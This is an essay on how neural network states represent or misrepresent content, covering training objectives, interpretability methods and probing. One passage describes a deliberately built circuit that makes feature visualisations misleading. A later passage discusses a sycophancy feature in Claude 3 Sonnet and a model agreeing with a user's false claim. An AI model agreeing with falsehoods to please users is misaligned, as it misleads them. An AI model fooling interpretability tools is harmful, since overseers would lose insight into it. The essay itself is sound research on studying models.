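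This suggests an answer to the commenter who imagined that no one had seen a cow at night. The network succeeded in training partly because the state was active when there were horses, and adding "or cow at night" to what the state represents doesn't help explain that success. We can therefore reject the disjunction even if training never discouraged it. But "dark four-legged outline" explains the success about as well as "horse" does, and if the state represents that outline, it isn't mistaken when a cow at night activates it. An appeal to function seems better at excluding arbitrary disjunctions than at settling whether a state represents an animal or its appearance.

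Shea counts design as one source of task functions but sets it aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because a designed function depends on what the designer had in mind. Steve, the other speaker in the dialogue, has a similar concern about image classifiers. We say that a classifier is wrong about a raccoon because we wanted it to pick out cats. Training can set its own standard, but it may not be the one the designers intended.

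### Judging a state by its predictions

Another reply to the dialogue, which doesn't appeal to functions, counts the horse state as mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who takes a cow for a horse may confidently expect to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and they will be wrong. If they instead think brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means.

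This view has the advantage of not requiring us to know a system's history. The commenter also wants to count perceptions as right or wrong when they have no bearing on survival, as when someone tells a star from a comet. However, an expectation of brown fur is itself a representation, so we would need to explain how it came to be about brown fur. We can avoid a regress if the prediction is an output we can compare directly with data, such as the brightness of a pixel. Some networks produce such outputs, but a classifier that outputs only an animal's name makes no prediction about what a torch would reveal.

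### Where error enters at each level

Baker and colleagues' three levels help explain why researchers can agree on all the measurements but disagree about whether a state is mistaken. At the level of information, the horse state represents both night cows and horses, because it depends statistically on both. Baker and colleagues make the same point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a piece of texture all at once, and none of these is the privileged content that its response must match to be correct.

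At the level of usability, whether a state is mistaken can depend on what we assume the system's task to be. People often see faces in electrical outlets and other objects. Baker and colleagues imagine that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds to these objects exactly as it does to faces, although the study from which they take the objects did find differences. Judged by information alone, the region correctly represents "face or face-like object". But if we assume that its task is to identify other people, it misrepresents the outlet as a face.

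Whether an internal state leads to error can also depend on what we assume later processing can read from it. Baker and colleagues imagine a case in which faces and face-like objects produce distinct activity patterns, but no linear decoder can fully separate them. The same can happen with a single number. Suppose some horses produce a value of 1, others 3, and cows seen at night 2. A decoder that applies one threshold must misclassify at least one of these groups, but one that measures the distance from 2 makes no mistakes.

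In both cases, whether the state counts as mistaken depends on something the researcher has assumed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at this level determines which task or decoder is the right one. The dependence on a decoder seems especially awkward for anyone who claims that the state itself is wrong. In the last layer of Qwen3-VL's language model, for example, a linear probe recovered depth poorly while a small nonlinear probe recovered it well. By this standard, the same activations misrepresent depth when read with the linear probe but not with the nonlinear one.

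To judge a state by its use, researchers can start from an actual mistake and look for the state that caused it. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, some internal state probably had the effect that would have been appropriate if an object had been there. Harding uses interventions to test for such effects. Baker and colleagues also describe an error they call misuse. In their example, a person wearing prism glasses still has usable information about where things are, so the fault may lie in how later processing uses it.

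Knowing a state's causal role may not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain structure, responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still debate whether its activity represents something like "frog food" or "small moving objects". Millikan and Neander disagree on much the same question.

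### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Harding requires that a representation be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. Yetman (2025) argues against this requirement in *Representation in large language models*. He proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

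The usual reason for requiring that a representation be able to misrepresent is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success, because the same representation can lead to reliable success or reliable failure, depending on how a system uses it. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto back to front will reliably get lost, while someone who holds the same map properly will reliably arrive. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly will still work for a driver who stays on the highways. Yetman also notes that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false.

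The two maps show that accuracy and success do not always go together. But both maps can misrepresent, and the second one does, so they count against a simple account of what error explains more than against Harding's criterion. Knowledge is a better counterexample to the criterion, because it cannot be false. Harding could still reply that the state that amounts to knowledge might have occurred when its content was false, and would then have been a mistaken belief.

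Yetman's conditions also don't settle what the horse state represents. A state can satisfy the information condition for horses even if other things also activate it, because any mutual information above zero is enough. The state also carries information about the disjunction, and the network's behaviour may be equally robust with respect to horses and the disjunction. Without the misrepresentation criterion, we can more easily establish that a network has representations, but we still need another basis for deciding when one is wrong.

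### The horse state under four training objectives

If functions come from training, what counts as an error should depend on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. To see how far the objective determines what counts as an error, suppose four networks with different objectives each have a state that is active for horses, and also for cows at night.

A classifier trained on labelled photographs gives each category a probability. Its loss for a photograph is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the label is "cow" and the classifier gave "cow" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. With a probability of 0.9, it would have been 0.1. If the horse state caused the lower probability, it contributed to an error by the standard used in training.

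But that standard is the label, and labels can be wrong. Suppose the annotators worked from the same dark photographs and labelled 15 of the 20 night cows as horses. Training then reinforces the state's activity for those cows. The network's function by reinforcement is to match the annotators, while its function by design is to find horses. Shea allows for such conflicts, as when a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate reward centres in its own brain and so acquires a task function that does not help it survive.

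The loss also applies only to the network's output. One commenter on the dialogue points out that later parts of a network may correct a detector's errors. If a separate state for horns cancels the effect of the horse state, the network gives the right answer and the loss is low. We could then say that the horse state was wrong and the network corrected the error, or that the horse state meant "large farm animal" all along and the horn state ruled out a horse. The labels fit both descriptions equally well.

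**Image-text matching.** An encoder like CLIP learns from batches of images and their captions. If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the scaled similarity between the vectors for image *i* and caption *j*, the loss for image *i* is

−log [ exp(*s<sub>ii</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) ].

CLIP's training loss for an image is low when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Training also compares each caption with the images in the batch in the same way.

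Suppose a photograph of a cow at night has a similarity of 5 to its own caption, "a cow in a field at night", and 0 to the only other caption, which is about a sandwich. The loss is 0.007. If we add the caption "a horse in a field at night", with a similarity of 6 because the horse state is active, the loss rises to 1.32, even though the network responds to the photograph identically in both batches. Real batches contain many more captions, and close competitors will turn up over a long training run, so training will put some pressure on the network to separate the two animals. The amount of pressure depends on which captions appear together and on what people write in them, and a caption like "evening walk" adds hardly any.

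People also write "horse" under photographs of statues, toys and paintings, and training rewards the encoder for matching those photographs to their captions. When the state is active for a bronze horse, it is wrong if it means the animal, but right if it means anything people call a horse in a caption. The training objective favours the caption meaning, although a developer who uses the encoder to count livestock would probably want the state to mean the animal.

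**Self-supervised learning.** In the DINO family, training takes different crops of one image and gives them to two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The loss is

−Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>T</sub>*(*k*) log *p<sub>S</sub>*(*k*),

where *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the weights that the teacher and the student give to each output *k*. These outputs have no assigned meanings. If the teacher gives two outputs weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the student's loss is 0.33 when it does the same and 2.08 when it reverses them. These values are the same whether the photograph shows a horse or a cow.

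The standard here is still consistency across crops of the same animal. The loss increases if the horse state is active for a crop of the cow's head but not for a crop of its flank. If the state is active for both, the loss can be as low as it would be for a horse. Training also has to prevent the network from giving every image the same output, so it rewards distinguishing some images from others, but it doesn't specify that horses should be distinguished from cows.

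DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a task in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. If the cow's head is hidden and the horse state leads the student to produce an output that suits a horse's head, the loss may go up. But the mismatch raises the loss only if the teacher's output differs for the two heads. Because the teacher is an averaged copy of the student, it may also fail to distinguish cows from horses in the dark, and then the objective won't reveal a mistake.

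Shea describes a similar indeterminacy in animals. People can learn the sound of a loon, a water bird, through general mechanisms that find patterns in what they hear. The function of these mechanisms is too general to determine whether the resulting state should track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Shea thinks a more specific function can arise once the animal uses the association to guide behaviour and feedback reinforces that behaviour. For a self-supervised encoder, this might happen when developers attach a classifier and train it on labelled examples of animals. The labels then provide a standard for the combined system. But if the encoder's weights stay frozen, that standard plays no part in producing the horse state.

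**Denoising.** Many image generators learn by removing noise. Developers mix random noise into a photograph and train the network to predict the noise or, equivalently, to estimate the clean photograph. When the network estimates the photograph, the loss is the average squared difference between the estimated and true pixels. In John's example from the dialogue, a noisy photograph of a cow at night activates the horse state, and the network restores it as a horse. Developers can check the result directly against the original photograph, so this objective fits the view that a state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions.

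The test is less decisive when there is a lot of noise. Suppose only a dark four-legged shape remains, and five out of six such shapes in the training photographs are horses. One pixel is 1 if there is a horn and 0 otherwise. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error for that pixel is 1/6, with an error of 0.139, compared with 0.167 for an estimate of 0. Training therefore favours a state that leans towards "horse", even though the squared error at this pixel is 0.69 whenever the animal is a cow. The loss is the same whether we say the state is wrong about each cow or take it to mean "probably a horse", which was a sound estimate and isn't refuted when the animal turns out to be a cow.

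The denoising objective also compares only pixels. A horse and a lifelike statue that produced identical photographs would produce identical losses, so nothing in denoising makes an internal state represent the horse rather than its appearance. A label can distinguish the horse from the statue if the person who wrote it had visited the field where the photograph was taken.

When the trained network generates a new picture, it starts from pure noise, so there is no original photograph that could make the horse state wrong, as there was during training. If the state becomes active while the network is generating a picture of a cow, it may be directing what the network draws rather than describing a scene.

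## How is content assigned to units, directions and whole activation spaces?

The earlier examples specified which pattern of activity was the horse state. In a real network, researchers must first choose which activations to interpret. They may pick a single unit (one of the values a layer computes) or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of units). They may also compare all of a layer's activations together. Since 2017 they have revised their methods several times, often because tests showed that labels were less reliable than they looked.

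### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each unit in a network by how well its activations outlined a particular kind of thing in photographs. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so each unit produces a grid of activations. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly at the level of individual pixels.

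For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared this region with the labelled region for every concept. The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the intersection over union,

IoU<sub>*k,c*</sub> = Σ |*M<sub>k</sub>* ∩ *L<sub>c</sub>*| / Σ |*M<sub>k</sub>* ∪ *L<sub>c</sub>*|,

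where *M<sub>k</sub>* is the region the unit highlights in an image, *L<sub>c</sub>* is the region labelled *c*, and the sums run over images. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, Bau and colleagues kept only the one with the highest score.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit's highlighted regions cover 1,000 small squares, dogs cover 10,000, and the two overlap in 500. The score is 500/10,500, or 0.048, so the unit counts as a dog detector, even though half of what it highlights isn't dog and it misses 95% of the dog area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This finding supports comparisons between networks more than the label of any one unit.

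Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test covered only units that people had been able to interpret in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. For one unit, the method's label was "crosswalk" and the person's was "horizontal lines". If a row of fence rails activates that unit, the activation is wrong under the "crosswalk" label but right under "horizontal lines".

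The vocabulary also limits what a label can capture. A unit that responds to something Broden has no word for will score badly, as the longer study *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges. Bau and colleagues also merged labels that differed only in position, which is a more serious limitation for map-like content. The source label "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg", so a unit that responded only to left legs would get the same label as one that responded to all legs.

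Single units were at least a reasonable place to look for concepts in these networks. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which made each new value a weighted sum of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotation lost no information and a later layer could have undone it.

But a unit that lines up with one concept can also respond to others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls such neurons polysemantic and gives the example of one that both cats and cars activate. Network Dissection would keep whichever label scored higher. If that was "car", the response to cats would look like a mistake, though it may be a second meaning.

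### Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation is a way to assign content to a unit without a list of concepts. Researchers look for the image that activates the unit most. They start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat, usually with constraints that make the result look more natural. They then look at the image, and if it is full of dog snouts, they conclude that the unit detects dog snouts.

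This conclusion assumes that the input that excites a unit most is a good guide to how the unit handles ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the two can be completely unrelated. They added a circuit of six units to the image classifier Inception-V1. One unit distinguished photographs from synthetic images, and its response determined which of two other units controlled the circuit's output. The circuit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation, a synthetic image generated to excite it strongly, could show a doughnut. When they gave every unit in the last layer a misleading visualisation this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different construction, they gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

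Few networks will contain a circuit built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that a good visualisation of the "cat" output should activate earlier layers much as photographs of cats do. They measured the correlation between activation patterns and scaled it so that 1 was the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 the value for photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

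Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem doesn't depend on how the images are made. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know one image that produces 1 and another that produces 0. If we guess 0.5 for every other image, we are never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller maximum error, because many different functions share the same extremes.

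Misrepresentation is hard to find with visualisations that show only what most excites a unit. A cow at night may activate the horse state, but less than an ideal horse would, so the cow won't appear in the visualisation. For a unit whose activation increases with distance, the visualisation would show only something very far away. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well.

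### Directions defined by examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for researchers to define a concept with their own pictures. To study stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce at one layer. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped photographs.

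The classifier is a simple probe, but Kim and colleagues used its vector to ask whether the concept affects the network's output. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for image *x*, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the function that turns it into a score for class *k*, and *v* is the concept vector, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h<sub>k</sub>*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

*S*(*x*) is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves in the direction of the concept. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of a class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

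The pictures in a set usually have more than one thing in common. Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of "CEOs" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three photographs most similar to the vector showed pinstripes, which they suggest may be related to the ties or suits a CEO might wear. The people who chose the pictures supplied the label "CEO", but the vector may represent the clothes.

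Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and rejected a concept unless its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random photographs, but the TCAV score may still depend on which random photographs are used, even when *N* is large. Suppose the true concept direction has no effect on the zebra score, and the gradient is the same for every zebra photograph. Each estimated vector will still tilt slightly toward or away from the gradient, so *S*(*x*) will be positive for all the zebra photographs or negative for all of them. The TCAV score will then be 1 or 0, however small the tilt.

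A concept also does not keep the same direction throughout a network. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found no vectors for "striped" that were consistent across the layers it examined. In another dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The researchers suspect that vectors from different layers represent different components of the same concept, in which case the label "cross" covers several things.

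### Splitting activations into sparse features

Concept vectors only help researchers find concepts they already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the directions first, which researchers then name. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a feature as a direction in activation space. Researchers look beyond single units because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by giving them overlapping directions.

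A layer with two units can illustrate this. Let "dog" have the direction (1, 0), "bicycle" (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, and replace any negative result with zero. A photograph of a dog alone produces (1, 0), which reads as 1 for "dog" and 0 for the others. A dog with a bicycle produces (0.5, 0.87), which reads as 0.5 for each and 0 for "tree". If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0. So the arrangement works well only when few features are active at once. Graded readings are also harder to interpret, since 0.5 for "dog" could mean a weakly active feature or a fully active one with a bicycle beside it.

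A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this overlap. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a typical example. For each patch of an image, the autoencoder turns a vector *x* of 768 numbers into 8,192 feature values *z*, and then tries to rebuild the vector:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),  *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

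ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The training loss is the mean squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*, plus a penalty proportional to the average size of the feature values, which keeps most of them at or near zero. Other versions instead keep only the *k* largest values. The loss doesn't specify what any feature should represent. Researchers, or a language model, label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

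The best-known use of the method was in 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepted images. Chalmers notes that its largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only around 100 active at a time. One seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, and was active for both text about the bridge and pictures of it. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude did the interpreting. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate feature, which is a mistake only if the feature's label is right.

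In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on image encoders by measuring how well a label predicts a feature's activity. They cut each image into a grid of 16 squares and used one model to caption every square. They then gave a language model the captions and activation levels for five images that strongly activated a feature, and it generated a label for what the feature responded to. The language model used this label to predict the activation in each square of ten more images, half strongly activating and half random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

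Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset, the autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average label score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations closely from features whose labels predict little. The captions may partly explain the low scores, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the captioning model for textures, shapes and colours, so a feature that tracked distance would probably get a low score even if it did so perfectly. The language model's scores correlated with those of 16 people at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

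In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) started from photographs of birds that people had annotated with labels such as "striped belly", and found up to three features that together were active for roughly the photographs with that label. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. If the features are labelled correctly, changing the belly from plain to striped should switch the "striped" features on and the "plain" features off. Suppose that over 100 such pairs the "striped" features switch on 60 times, the "plain" features switch off 30 times, and neither ever does the reverse. The score is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

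This score fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder with random weights, as it should. A popular alternative, the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that features could match the annotations better but respond worse to the edits. For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Features in the larger autoencoders may have responded to something that usually accompanies a striped belly, such as other markings of the same species.

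A good score on this test doesn't show what later layers do with a feature, because the edits change the picture and so test only what activates the feature. Klotz and colleagues also treat every feature as either on or off, and deliberately penalize a feature if its different strengths mark different concepts. If a feature's strength increased smoothly with distance, it would be on for both near and far objects, and the test would miss most of its content.

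### Describing CLIP's components in words

CLIP offers another source of labels, because it places images and texts in the same vector space. In its transformer version, each component, such as an attention head (a part that moves information between patches), adds its output to a running total. Apart from a final rescaling, the image vector *v* is therefore a sum of contributions *v<sub>c</sub>*, one from each component *c*. For a text with vector *u*,

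*v* · *u* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *v<sub>c</sub>* · *u*,

so researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the match between a picture and a phrase. They do this for many pictures, then search a long list of phrases for those that best account for how one component's contribution varies. If the best phrases for a head are all colour words, they label it a colour head.

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a match score of 0.30 with "a dog", and one attention head directly contributes 0.18 of it. Without that direct contribution the score would be 0.12, so the head matters for the score. But the head might be responding to the lawn in the photograph rather than the dog, if the dogs in CLIP's training pictures were often on lawns. The calculation also leaves out any indirect effect the head has by changing what later components compute.

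As with Network Dissection, the label can only be as good as the list of phrases. Chiaburu and colleagues similarly object that tools such as CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, which describe single units, either need a set of concepts in advance or produce broad descriptions that aren't tied to a place in the image.

### Comparing whole activation spaces

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, does without labels for the parts. A researcher shows a network a set of images, records the activation vector *h<sub>i</sub>* for each image *i*, and calculates a dissimilarity for every pair, often

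*D<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 − *r*(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two vectors. The researcher then makes a second table of dissimilarities for the same images, from another network, a brain, people's judgements or a measured property such as distance. A high rank correlation between the two tables means that images which are alike in one are alike in the other.

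If we take similarity to be content, though, we can miss very large errors. In the earlier example, four surfaces are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and we can use the absolute difference between values as the dissimilarity. A network that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 reverses near and far but gets every pairwise difference right, so its rank correlation with the true differences is 1. Reading B, which gives 1, 3, 2 and 4, has a rank correlation of only 0.17, even though its root-mean-square error is much smaller, at 0.71 metres against 2.24 for the reversed network.

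A match in similarity can also be too easy to get. Klotz and colleagues tested a measure of how well a sparse autoencoder preserves which images are close neighbours, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones. Shea's account also requires that later processing use the match, which a table of dissimilarities cannot show.

### From a label to a claim

Suppose one of these methods labels a unit "dog", and the label passes every test. We then know the topic of the unit's activity but not when that activity would be correct, because the word "dog" by itself is neither true nor false. To get a correctness condition, we have to specify what property the activity attributes, and to what.

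A unit's label can stand for several different claims. Suppose the unit is active at one patch in each of three photographs. The patch shows a dog in the first, a toy dog in the second, and an empty basket in the third, where the dog is on the other side of the room.

| Claim | Dog at the patch | Toy dog at the patch | Basket at the patch, dog elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog at this place | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
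| Something at this place looks like a dog | Right | Right | Wrong |
| There is a dog somewhere in view | Right | Wrong | Right |

Network Dissection implicitly uses a claim close to the first, because it scores a unit on whether each highlighted pixel belongs to a dog. An active "dog" unit at a position in the grid then works like a marker on a map. But this claim comes from the researchers' choice of score. If later layers only use the unit's average activation over the whole image, the third claim describes its role better. A sparse feature of a single vector for the whole image has no position, so something else would have to determine where the dog is supposed to be.

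A list of active labels leaves out even more, including how the concepts are combined. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The same problem arises with spatial relations in pictures. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies how vision-language models judge whether machinery might strike a worker on a construction site. Features for "worker" and "excavator" could both be active whether the worker is beside the machine or 50 metres away. The paper therefore ranks sparse features separately by how well they distinguish the worker, the excavator and the relation between them.

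Some features may not represent anything. Chalmers describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled "sycophancy", that is active when the model is being sycophantic. He notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a disposition or character trait of the model. The model could also have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but he thinks the results don't make this clear.

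Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a closed door and says the door is open, and the model agrees. A feature that is active during replies like this might represent that the user is mistaken, in which case it could be right or wrong about the user. Or it might just be part of the mechanism that produces agreement, and not be right or wrong about anything. Amplifying the feature could make the model more agreeable in either case. A more informative test would be whether the feature is also active when the model accurately describes one person flattering another, because that reply is about sycophancy without being sycophantic.

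## What does a successful probe show, and what does it assume?

Probes seem well suited to finding out whether a state is right or wrong because their outputs have the form of claims, for example that a surface is far away or five metres away, whereas a label such as "dog" only names a topic. Researchers choose the form of the claim and train the probe to produce it, so what a successful probe shows about the network depends on several assumptions.

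### Two probes for one vector

Suppose we want to sort patches of photographs into categories. A linear probe multiplies a patch's activation vector *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a constant for each category, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*,  *p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*).

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average loss, where the loss on each example is −log *p<sub>k</sub>* for the correct category *k*. Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on examples held back from training is below some threshold.

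Suppose the probe has two categories, "far" and "near", and each activation has only two numbers. The activation for the door's patch is (2, 1). The weights are (1, 0) for "far" and (0, 1) for "near", and the constants are zero. The scores are 2 for "far" and 1 for "near", so the probe gives "far" a probability of 0.73.

A dense probe predicts a value at every position in the image. For depth it needs one list of weights *w* and one constant *c*, which it applies to the vector *h<sub>i</sub>* of each patch:

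*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* = *w* · *h<sub>i</sub>* + *c*.

Training reduces the average squared difference between *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* and the measured distance *y<sub>i</sub>*, over all patches and images. With *w* = (3, −1) and *c* = 0, the probe predicts five metres for the vector (2, 1). *Into the Rabbit Hull* writes all such predictions as *Y* = *AW*<sup>T</sup>, where *A* has a row for each activation vector and *W* has a row for each output. Its DINOv2 encoder produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a depth probe of this kind can produce a whole depth map with only 769 learned numbers, the 768 weights in *w* and the constant *c*.

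### Does the network make the same distinction?

Researchers choose a probe's categories, and the network may not use them. Suppose a network has one feature for horses, with the direction (1, 0), and another for doors, with the direction (0, 1). We label patches by whether they show "a horse or a door". A linear probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 will classify every patch correctly, even if no later layer treats horses and doors alike. This is a new form of the disjunction problem, because a probe can combine contents that the network represents separately.

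Harding argues that a probe's success on new examples shows that a correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense, since a mere coincidence would not generalise. But the probe for "a horse or a door" would also generalise perfectly. Its success would show that some decoder could exploit the information, and we would need other evidence that the network does.

If a sparse autoencoder has split the activations into features, we can check which ones a linear probe relies on. When the activations *A* are approximately *ZD*, where *Z* holds the feature values and *D* their directions, the probe's output *Y* is approximately *Z*(*DW*<sup>T</sup>), where *W* holds the probe's weights, so each feature contributes its value multiplied by its alignment with those weights. *Into the Rabbit Hull* used this to study how linear probes classify images with DINOv2, and found that some of the features the probes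 relied on were active everywhere in the image except on the object. A probe that outputs "rabbit" may therefore depend partly on activity at patches that show no rabbit, and its success doesn't mean that any one state stands for rabbits.

### False labels and true ones

A probe learns to reproduce whatever labels it gets. If annotators mistook most cows photographed at night for horses, a probe trained and tested on their labels can score well by repeating the mistake. Random mistakes in the test labels instead lower an accurate probe's score. If a test has two categories and 5% of its labels are wrong, a probe that classifies every photograph correctly will score 95%.

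True labels cause a less obvious problem. The corridor grid puts everything at five-eighths of its true distance. A linear probe trained on measured distances will learn to multiply by 8/5, so its output for the door will be eight metres. Its error will be zero, although every value in the grid is wrong if the state represents distance in metres. The same training would also correct for a grid in which every sign was reversed. Training selects whichever decoding best fits the true labels, so a low error mostly shows that the information is present and can't show that the network's own scale is right.

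Mistakes in a network's activations show up in a probe's output when the probe had no chance to learn to correct them. Suppose researchers train a probe on ordinary rooms, and its output then shows a deep corridor where there is only a painted wall. That is some evidence that the state itself is wrong. But if they add hundreds of painted corridors, with measured distances, to the training set, and the activations carry any sign that a surface is painted, the probe may learn to use that sign to cancel the illusion. The same activations will then look accurate. Researchers looking for misrepresentation should therefore choose the probe's training scenes carefully.

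### Reading information or computing it

A photograph's pixels contain nearly all the information that a depth estimation system uses. If we trained a large enough probe on raw pixels, it would learn to estimate depth itself, and its success would not be evidence about any other network. A large probe on a middle layer could also be doing the estimation itself. Researchers have developed several checks for this, mostly in work on language models.

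One check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a version of this check on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. They kept its lowest layer and randomized all the weights above it. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reached 95.7% accuracy on the next layer up, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. So most of that accuracy was available without any training above the lowest layer. An untrained image encoder also preserves a good deal of information about brightness, colour and position, so a depth probe needs a similar comparison.

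A second check keeps the network and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and found these values for probes on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors:

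| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real task hardly differs among the three probes, so it doesn't show how much each can memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, as did training on fewer sentences. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

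Researchers can also limit a probe's size directly. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe a tool that penalizes a linear probe's loss in proportion to the sum of the singular values of *W*. This sum roughly measures how many independent directions the probe uses. They recommend training probes of different sizes and looking for the point where accuracy still rises but selectivity begins to fall, because past that point the probe may be fitting the labels by itself.

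### A selectivity of seven points

Suppose a probe sorts patches of photographs into "near" and "far". The control task assigns labels by kind of object, since photographs don't consist of words. We toss a coin for each kind to choose its label, so every chair might count as "near" and every lamp as "far", wherever they stand. The probe scores 92% on the real labels and 85% on the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity is seven percentage points.

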